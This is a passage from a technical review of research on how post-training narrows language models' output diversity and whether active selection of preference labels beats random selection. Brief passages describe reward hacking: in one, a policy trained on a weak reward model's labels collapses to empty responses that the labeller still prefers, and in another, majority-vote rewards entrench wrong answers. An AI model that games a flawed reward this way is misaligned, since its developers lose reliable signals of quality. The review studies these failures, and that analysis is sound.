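| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu-3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

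In the Qwen comparison, post-training as a whole had a large effect. Liu attributes the collapse mainly to DPO because of the Zephyr results, but the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is only five questions. The average number of groups fell by 0.65 during SFT and 0.62 during DPO, so by that measure the two stages contributed about equally. In the Tulu-3 lineage, the number of groups rose after SFT. DPO therefore doesn't always reduce diversity, and the size of the effect depends on the training recipe.

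Liu also argues that DPO reduces variation between responses while leaving much of the token entropy intact. In the Zephyr lineage, average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 after DPO (66% remained), while average entropy over groups fell from 2.170 to 1.897 (87% remained). Variation between responses therefore fell proportionally less than token entropy in this lineage, which is the opposite of the pattern Liu describes.

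The results also depend heavily on how Liu groups the responses. Grouping by the similarity of their embeddings raises the share of questions whose responses all fall into one group from 40% to 79%. Grouping by two-way entailment, as Kuhn and colleagues do, gives only 6% to 9% on the 200-question subset, compared with 28.5% for grouping by shared character sequences. With two embedding models, the responses formed one group on 78% and 92% of 50 questions, but the correlation between the models' group counts for individual questions was only 0.033. Liu presents this as a sign of robustness, but it would be a problem for a developer who needs to know which questions have lost their variation.

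The results reported for different thresholds are also inconsistent. Requiring more overlap before merging two responses can only split groups, so fewer questions should end up with a single group. Yet the reported share of single-group questions rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5.

Longer responses reduce the measured effect. On a set of 50 questions, the share whose samples all fell into one group was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens per response, 10% with a limit of 100 and 8% with a limit of 200. Many preference prompts call for longer answers than that. Liu's prompts are all questions with right answers, so the study doesn't test whether the remaining variation predicts what people prefer.

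### Which stage is responsible?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through three lineages. The Think lineage begins with training on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct lineage starts from the resulting model and continues training on data from more sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third lineage, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

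They drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the samples. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both lineages that used it. DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct, whose broader SFT data had preserved more of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lineages mainly to the data, although retraining an already narrowed model may also have had an effect. Telling the Think models to answer without writing out their reasoning lowered their accuracy but didn't restore diversity.

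Karouzos and colleagues agree with Liu that DPO can narrow a policy and that the recipe matters, but they disagree with Liu's claim that SFT largely preserves diversity. They disagree partly because Liu counts only questions on which variation has disappeared completely, while Karouzos and colleagues also measure partial losses. Measured by Liu's own average number of groups, SFT narrowed Zephyr as much as DPO did. The two studies also use different training data, and learning from only two teachers is an unusually narrow form of SFT.

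The loss of diversity also varied by task. The Think lineage lost 79% of its diversity on TruthfulQA and 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. On creative writing, both lineages lost about 63%, while their stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's.

Preference training reduces variation partly by removing errors. To estimate how much of the loss this explains, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct responses only. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. For mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and for following precise instructions, 83% remained. A developer can't tell from a fall in entropy alone how much of it came from removing errors.

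RL-Zero's models produced more diverse outputs but were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. The study doesn't test how well variation between samples predicts errors, but it did find that on TruthfulQA, the majority answer of 16 samples was right less often than a single response generated by always choosing the most probable token. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging on the misconceptions that the questions test.

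### Comparing scores from different rounds

In active preference learning, the policy that generates the samples is also the one whose outputs become less varied with training. Muldrew and colleagues' loop restarts from the original weights each round, but later policies are still trained on more labels. If DPO reduces variation in the policy's outputs, entropy will tend to fall from round to round, even on unlabeled prompts.

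Fixed entropy thresholds are unreliable because preference training lowers entropy. In the Zephyr lineage, average token entropy was 1.055 nats after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. A rule that sends every prompt above 1 nat for labelling would therefore select a question of average entropy before DPO but not afterwards, even though UltraFeedback, the preference dataset for this DPO run, may contain nothing about the question's subject. These figures compare stages of training, so they are only indirect evidence of how entropy changes between rounds of labelling.

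Ranking prompts within each round avoids the need for a threshold, but it works only if training reduces output diversity by a similar proportion on all prompts. After SFT, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics and 54% on harder geometry problems. If two prompts from these sets had started with equal diversity, the geometry prompt would now have one and a half times as much. This difference may be useful if the easier problem needs fewer labels, but the developer can't assume that it does.

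Another option is to score every round with the same frozen model, such as the reference policy. The scores would then be comparable across rounds, but they would not reflect what the policy had learned from the labels.

Narrowing also leaves fewer useful pairs to label, because more of the policy's responses to a prompt say the same thing.

### Training a policy to agree with itself

Some methods directly reward agreement between samples. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to problems without known solutions and train the model to prefer consistent answers over inconsistent ones. On a set of logic puzzles, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters did better after this training than the 70-billion-parameter version.

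Majority-vote rewards apply the same idea in reinforcement learning. A response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the samples, and 0 otherwise. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a policy's most likely answer is right on 70 of 100 questions. Before training, its answers to the other 30 may vary more, which would help a developer find them. If training runs to its limit, the policy gives the same answer to each question every time and still gets 30 wrong. Majority voting is no more accurate than before, and entropy is zero on every question, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. Low entropy is no longer evidence that an answer is right, because the training was meant to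 produce it.

When the majority answer is wrong, each update makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The paper found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, and its method gives more weight to votes that pass a check with an external tool.

*TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting such rewards, shows why developers might overlook the problem. In an audit of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, rewards given to wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training. Overall reward accuracy stayed high because wrong answers outside the majority correctly received no reward. Suppose 8 of 32 responses share one wrong answer, 2 are right, and the other 22 are wrong in various ways. Only the 8 are rewarded, so every rewarded response is wrong,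 but the rewards are still 69% accurate because the other 22 wrong responses correctly receive nothing.

The harm doesn't always spread to other problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a model trained on 32 problems, where the model's majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them at the start. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on two mathematics competitions had risen. Presumably the model learned something general about solving problems even as it settled on wrong answers to the training problems.

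Collapse becomes more likely as the number of training problems increases. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to habits that affect every answer in the same way, such as a preference for a particular value. Every problem reinforces such a habit, while a change that affects only one problem is reinforced only by that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared component prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how a collapsed model can put the same kind of self-consistent but incorrect answer in the answer box, which earns the reward.

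*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the policy can earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. The paper argues that this prevents a general collapse. However, a majority vote still decides which answer gets the reward, so training would reinforce reasoning that leads to the majority answer even when that answer is wrong.

### Can the lost variation be recovered?

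Token entropy is the easiest replacement, because it needs only one response and no further training. Liu tested it as an uncertainty estimate and found an AUROC of 0.603 on questions with one group, which is only slightly better than guessing. In half of TruthfulQA's categories, higher token entropy was associated with right answers rather than wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724, but response length alone reached 0.849, and adding token entropy to length improved the result by only 0.002.

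Sampling from the base model has better support. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, took 50 samples per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the fraction of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly.

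Their explanation is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement in the pre-training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If we count only right and wrong, its average loss is 0.696 nats per question. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training should make this change if it is easy to learn. The model can make the change only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics, which the theory allows because they usually can't predict their answer until they have worked it out.

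DPO's loss depends on predicted preferences between responses, so it doesn't correct the probabilities of answers in this way. In the Zephyr lineage, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the model trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Liu found that, in the same lineage, SFT reduced the average number of groups as much as DPO did. The two studies used different checkpoints and questions, but together their results suggest that the amount of narrowing doesn't by itself determine how much it harms the estimate.

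*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was better calibrated than its chat version, whose answers depended more on how the question was worded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, so the prompt format may explain some of the difference.

One advantage of using a base model to choose preference labels is that it stays the same between rounds. But its calibration was tested on questions with right answers, and it doesn't learn from the labels. Counting groups can also fail when nearly every sample forms its own group. Liu's Qwen base model averaged 9.26 groups in ten samples and an entropy of 2.158 nats out of a possible 2.303, so this grouping leaves little room to distinguish one question from another.

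Diversity-preserving training tries to prevent this loss of variation. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears among the samples, which cancels the advantage of already common responses. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, this reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. If the reward model overrates a rare response, though, the division would raise its reward even further.

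*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts. One, with weight $\alpha$, rewards entropy, and the other, with weight $\beta$, rewards responses that are probable under the reference policy. Maximising the new objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the usual policy. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy reproduces the population's preferences, apart from the influence of the reference policy. If 55% of readers prefer one of two poems that are equally likely under the reference policy, the trained policy writes that poem 55% of the time.

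The paper found that values between these two settings worked best, partly because some disagreement in the labels is error. At $\alpha = 1$, variation between samples would reflect how people's preferences are split, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Choosing prompts with high entropy would then favour the autumn poems, for which more labels are least useful. Restoring a policy's diversity therefore does not necessarily make it more useful for choosing what to label.

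Dierking and colleagues go further and let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, so the entropy over perspectives reflects the developer's choice. H-DPO and DivPO also aim to preserve diversity during preference optimisation. H-DPO adds an entropy bonus to DPO, and DivPO favours rare, high-quality responses when choosing training pairs. Liu does not test whether these two methods or the split penalty can restore uncertainty estimates.

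*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) directly trains a model so that the distribution of meanings across its repeated samples is calibrated. The method relies on correct answers clustering in meaning while wrong answers scatter, which doesn't happen when the request is for a poem about autumn.

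## Experiments on choosing which responses to label

Variation between samples is often a poor measure of ignorance, but it may still help a developer with a labelling budget decide which responses to label. A score is useful for this purpose if labelling the responses selected with it produces a better model than labelling the same number chosen at random.

Random selection is a hard baseline to beat. It takes no computation, covers each type of prompt in proportion to its frequency, and is not biased towards long answers, ties or mislabelled pairs.

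### Early results with small policies

In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues tested their selection rules on two policies with 774 and 805 million parameters. One, a version of GPT-2, completed film reviews from the IMDB website, and the labels favoured positive reviews. The other, from the Pythia family, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs in batches of 128 and also judged the trained policies on 1,024 test prompts, comparing the reviews with the untrained policy's and the summaries with ones that people had written. The table gives average win rates over nine random seeds:

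| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

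Choosing prompts by entropy alone made almost no difference compared with choosing them at random. The gap was never more than 2 points and was always within two standard errors.

Choosing pairs with large implicit margins helped. On reviews, it reached 87% with 512 labels, while random selection reached 88% with 768, so choosing by margin took about a third fewer labels to get a similar result. Its advantage over random selection shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768. On summaries, the advantage was 4 points at 512 labels, or about 2.7 standard errors.

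Filtering prompts by entropy before selecting by margin added 2 points on reviews at the two largest budgets, but had no consistent effect on summaries. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using margins alone, which also avoids the extra sampling. Their results give little support to using entropy to choose what to label, although later work often associates entropy with their method.

### The same rule on newer models

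*Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April 2026, repeats the comparison on four newer policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts test harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The labellers include a weak reward model (DeBERTa), one trained to judge safety (Beaver), a strong one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, and three sizes of GPT-5. In each setting, the same labeller also compares the trained policy with the SFT model it started from.

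Each run uses 10,000 prompts and 625 training steps with a batch size of 64, and the paper repeats it with three seeds. The active method uses Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which applies entropy first and then margins. Both methods get the same number of labels.

The paper concludes that active selection brings little or no benefit. Its full results are somewhat worse than that. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, labeller and policy, including all six in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels:

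| Policy | Prompts | Labeller | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

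After active selection, Qwen2.5-7B won about half of the comparisons with its starting model, so the labeller detected no improvement. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the methods was 19 points, and the standard deviation across seeds was about 1 point.

Active selection did much better in a few combinations with weaker labellers, but the win rates in those combinations can be meaningless. In one run, training on Beaver's labels shortened Gemma-2B's responses from an average of 206 characters to zero. After 500 steps, all 16 responses in a sample were empty, and Beaver still preferred them to the original policy's responses more than 70% of the time.

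To detect such failures, the paper also measures how training changes a policy's average accuracy on standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B's average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random selection when Beaver supplied the labels and by 12.4 points when DeBERTa did. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point with either labeler. The paper suggests that active selection may make fragile training runs more stable.

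This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The 9.6-point loss is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 15.9, about what we would see if two runs barely changed and one lost 28 points. Runs with active selection also collapsed on the instruction prompts. Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa's labels lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 under random selection.

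Average losses of more than 9 points occurred in six combinations with random selection and three with active selection. If each reflects one collapsed run, 6 of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and 3 of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study is also a limited test of Muldrew and colleagues' recommendation because it doesn't test margins without entropy. The combined rule did about as well as margins alone in the earlier experiments, but the entropy score favours prompts with long answers, so it may do more harm where response lengths vary widely than on film reviews.

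The newer study's training settings also imply a much larger budget of about 10,000 labelled pairs per run, compared with at most 768 in the 2024 experiments, where the advantage on reviews was already shrinking. It reports win rates only at the end of training, so active selection could still help with the first few hundred labels.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the result to strong pre-training. On this view, modern models need only slight steering, and almost any sample of their responses is informative enough. That could explain why active selection fails to help, but not why it does 19 points worse. The study doesn't test this explanation, because it has no weak policy for comparison.

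### The cost of selection

On one H200 GPU, a cycle of selecting pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection. This 20.2-fold difference is the paper's main practical argument against active selection. The extra time is spent generating more candidate responses and calculating their entropies and margins.

But the ratio compares only the methods' computing time, while the purpose of selection is to save labels. Suppose that each cycle uses 64 labels and that an hour on the GPU costs 3 dollars. The extra 172 seconds then cost 14 cents, or about a fifth of a cent per label. At the 1.30 dollars that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a human-labelled pair, selection would cover its cost by saving about one label in 600. At one or two cents for a synthetic pair, it would have to save between 11% and 22% of them. Where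 people supply the labels, the better reason to reject selection is therefore that it saved no labels in this study, not that it increased computing time twentyfold.

Computing margins requires much less sampling than estimating entropy. On the Reddit posts, Muldrew and colleagues scored 2,048 pairs to choose 128, so each label required 32 generated summaries. Ranking by entropy beforehand added 512 per label. Random selection requires only the two summaries being compared.

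### Choosing pairs by uncertainty about the reward

A more direct approach is to use an ensemble of reward models to find the pair of responses whose preference is most uncertain, and label that pair. Melikidze and colleagues compare this with several other rules. They have thirty language models respond to each of about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each rule picks two of the thirty responses, and a Qwen 3 judge with 235 billion parameters labels the pair. They estimate uncertainty using twenty heads on a frozen reward model, and train again after every 64 labels.

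They then use each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended requests. The reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. The table gives the gains over the starting model, together with the judge's average scores, out of five, for the winning and losing responses:

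| Rule | Pair it picks | Policy gain | Reward model gain | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
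| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen against a 0.6-billion one | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

InfoMax is the closest to textbook active learning, and it produced a worse policy than random selection. The same was true on three other collections of prompts. InfoMax's reward models scored higher than those from random selection on three of the four collections and lower on the other. Its uncertainty estimates may therefore help to find pairs that are useful for training a reward model but not for training a policy.

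The judge's scores explain the difference. DPO trains the policy to favour the winning response in each labelled pair, so the quality of that response matters as well as the information the label gives about preferences. InfoMax tends to pick responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality makes them hard to predict. Its winning responses average 3.67, below the 4.04 average for all responses in the random pairs, including the losers. Double Thompson sampling, by contrast, picks two excellent responses, which leaves little difference between them for DPO to learn.

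DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) avoids both problems. It draws a random reward for each response from that response's confidence interval and picks the response with the highest reward. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB uses the ends of the intervals instead of random draws. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

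Melikidze and colleagues don't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because they include no version that simply pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average reward across the ensemble. A baseline without an uncertainty estimate, in which the judge scores all thirty responses and the best is paired with the worst, gained 0.111. DeltaQwen, which needs no labels because it always assumes that the larger model's response is better, trained the best policy in the table. For DPO, most of the benefit seems to come from a large gap in quality between the paired responses, and an uncertainty estimate is only one way to find such a gap. DeltaQwen did poorly for reward models, which suggests that they need more varied comparisons.

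Some gains are also smaller in repeated runs. Over five seeds, the policy gain averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection. The reward model gain averaged 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from random selection, although the repeated runs may have used settings tuned for policies. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO, DRTS gained 0.181 and random selection 0.166, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between seeds in their SimPO runs.

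The active learning loop took 32 GPU hours, compared with about 600 to generate all the responses and another 600 to score them with the judge. In practice, the judge would need to score only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU hours if every response took the same time, but a developer would still have to generate all thirty. DRTS depends on having weak responses for good ones to beat. Its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest models as candidates, but to 0.017 with only the fifteen largest.

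The theory of active learning can lead to the opposite conclusion. Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair in a fixed pool correctly. They present an algorithm based on experimental design and a simpler greedy rule that subtracts the margin from its uncertainty. Their guarantee on the number of labels covers only the first. If one knew the true margins, the ideal plan would spread the labels to minimise the largest ratio of a pair's uncertainty to its margin.

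Suppose each pair tests a separate feature. The uncertainty in a pair's margin is then inversely proportional to the square root of its share of the labels. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is therefore the same for every pair when each share is proportional to one over the margin squared. Ignoring a small correction for the logistic function, a pair with a margin of 0.1 should get 100 times as many labels as a pair with a margin of 1. This allocation is sensible if every pair's order matters equally. But Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO learned most from the pairs with the largest gaps, which would get very few labels under this allocation.

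Zhao and Jun report that their methods beat existing ones on reward model accuracy and on choosing the best of several responses. These measures don't show how the labels would affect a policy trained on them. Zhou and Biyik's timing comparison of their subspace method on simulated robots and mazes doesn't show this either.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The policy is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the paper's algorithm matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

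A simulator supplied these labels instead of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, gave each response a reward. The simulator used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the two rewards to the probability that one response would be preferred, then chose between them at random with that probability. The training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. The same simulator then compared each trained policy with the SFT model on 1,000 new prompts.

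The tenfold saving combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues compare four algorithms, which differ as follows:

| Algorithm | Where the responses come from | Which pair gets a label | How training proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model | A random pair | One reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | A random pair | Both start again at each replacement |
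| Online | The latest policy, updated every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses at random | Both continue from their current weights, with the nudge |
| Information-directed | As in online | The two of 16 on whose preference the ensemble disagrees most | As in online |

The difference between the last two rows is the best measure of how much using uncertainty helps. Both algorithms generate sixteen responses per prompt, train the policy in the same way and use the same number of labels. The information-directed version adds an ensemble of 100 small networks, which increases the number of parameters by well under 5%. It selects for labeling the pair of responses whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble. It also replaces the reward model's final linear layer with a small network, but Asghari and colleagues say this change did not help the other algorithms.

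They report that the online algorithm did much better than the offline one, and that selecting by uncertainty brought a further large improvement. The tenfold figure covers both improvements together, and they don't give a separate number for selecting by uncertainty. They also don't state how many times they ran each algorithm.

Continuous updates help because the policy improves as labels arrive, so later labels are for better responses. Under the offline method, even the last of the 200,000 labels is for a pair of responses from the original SFT model. The online algorithm also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, while the offline algorithm uses random pairs, so comparing the two algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of using responses from the updated policy.

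The affirmative nudge solves a different problem. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. In this algorithm, the weight that a response $y$ gets in the policy update, when paired with $y'$, is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the nudge, a small positive constant. Suppose the reward model gives $y$ a 60% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update reinforces $y$ with weight 0.1 and suppresses $y'$ with the same weight. If $\epsilon = 0.02$, the weights become 0.12 and −0.08. Two tied responses each get 0.02 instead of zero, so training slightly reinforces whatever the policy has just written.

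The nudge prevented the deterioration. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also prevented it, but gave worse results. The nudge doesn't use an estimate of uncertainty, and the online and information-directed algorithms both include it. It therefore contributes to the tenfold saving over the offline method but can't explain the difference between the online and information-directed algorithms.

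Asghari and colleagues illustrate their selection rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. Of sixteen responses, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A random pair will often resemble the first pair, and labeling it adds no useful information. Part of the gain could therefore come from avoiding duplicates. Grouping responses by meaning could also do this without an ensemble, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

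The paper's most striking figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fit each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extend it. At one million labels, they expect the information-directed algorithm to match an offline run with one billion, which would be a thousandfold saving. But the offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000.

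The estimated saving is also very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Two algorithms have the same win rate when their values of $(n/a)^b$ are equal, so the number of offline labels needed is proportional to the number of information-directed labels raised to the power $r$, where $r$ is the information-directed exponent divided by the offline exponent. The saving grows from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million if $r$ is about 2.2. If $r$ were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times.

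The simulator also makes the task easier than it would be with people. Its choices are noisy, but the noise exactly follows the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the assumption used to train the reward model. A single function generates all the preferences, so no groups have conflicting tastes. Asghari and colleagues did choose a simulator with far more parameters than the policy so that its preferences would be complex. Still, a result with simulated labels doesn't establish how many human labels the method would save.

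### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they select different things from different pools:

| Study | Policy size | What the rule chooses | Candidates | Labeller | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues, entropy | Under 1 billion | Prompts | The policy's own responses | GPT-4 | No clear difference |
| Muldrew and colleagues, margin | Under 1 billion | Prompts with their pairs | Two responses per prompt from the policy | GPT-4 | Better |
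| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | 1.7 to 7 billion | Prompts, then pairs | The policy's own responses | Reward models and GPT-5 | Mixed, often worse |
| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | 8 billion | One pair for every prompt | Thirty models | Qwen 3 | Worse for policies |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS | 8 billion | One pair for every prompt | Thirty models | Qwen 3 | Much better with DPO |
| Asghari and colleagues | 9 billion | One pair for every prompt | Sixteen responses from the policy | Simulator based on Gemini | Better |

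Model strength doesn't explain the pattern. Asghari and colleagues trained the largest policy in the table, and selection helped it. If strong pre-training made selection useless, selection should have helped that policy least.

A more likely explanation is that some rules choose prompts while others choose only pairs. A rule that ranks prompts can fill the labelling budget with one kind of request, such as requests for long or open-ended answers, and neglect the rest. Labelling one pair for every prompt avoids this, because the mix of prompts stays the same whichever pair the rule picks. Rules that choose only pairs can still fail, as InfoMax did, but for a different reason.

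The size of the candidate pool determines how much a selection rule can improve on random choice. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs and thirty form 435. Many of these pairs will be near-duplicates or otherwise uninformative, so a rule that avoids them has an obvious advantage. With only two responses per prompt, the rule can only accept or reject the one pair.

It also matters whether a label trains the policy directly or trains a separate reward model. In DPO, the label acts directly on the two responses in the pair. A reward model can apply what it learns from the label to many new responses, and in Asghari and colleagues' algorithm it scores sixteen at a time. When they updated the policy without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline training but could not compete with their online method. They report that a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and others found that uncertainty-guided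 selection significantly improved reward models, though that study kept the policy fixed. This finding fits with InfoMax doing better for reward models than for policies.

Gleave and Irving's ensembles are an exception because they did not beat random selection even for a reward model. Asghari and colleagues used more ensemble members and gave each a fixed random component to keep them different. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but none of these experiments varies one without the other.

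All four studies of policies use a language model or reward model in place of human labellers, and in three of them the model that labelled the pairs also decided which policy was better. Any method that quickly fits the labeller's preferences, including mistaken ones, does well on such a test. Beaver's preference for empty responses is an extreme example of such a mistake.

### Ensembles against sampled scores

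None of these experiments compares an estimate from one policy's samples with one from an ensemble under the same labelling budget. Two studies test entropy and implicit margins without an ensemble, and the two that train ensembles test neither score. *RewardUQ* compares several kinds of uncertainty estimate but doesn't use them to choose which responses to label.

Comparing each method's advantage over random selection doesn't solve this, because "random" means something different in each study. For Melikidze and colleagues, it means two responses from thirty models of very different ability. For Asghari and colleagues, it means two of sixteen responses from the current policy. For Muldrew and colleagues, it means a random set of prompts with two responses each.

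The comparison would need few changes to Asghari and colleagues' set-up. The policy already generates sixteen responses to each prompt, and one could choose the pair to label in four ways: at random, at random among pairs that differ in meaning, by the largest implicit margin, or by the ensemble's disagreement. One could also estimate entropy from the same samples with almost no extra computation, and use it to choose prompts in a separate test. If each method had the same number of labels, updates and seeds, the gap between ensemble disagreement and random pairs that differ in meaning would measure how much the ensemble adds beyond avoiding duplicates.
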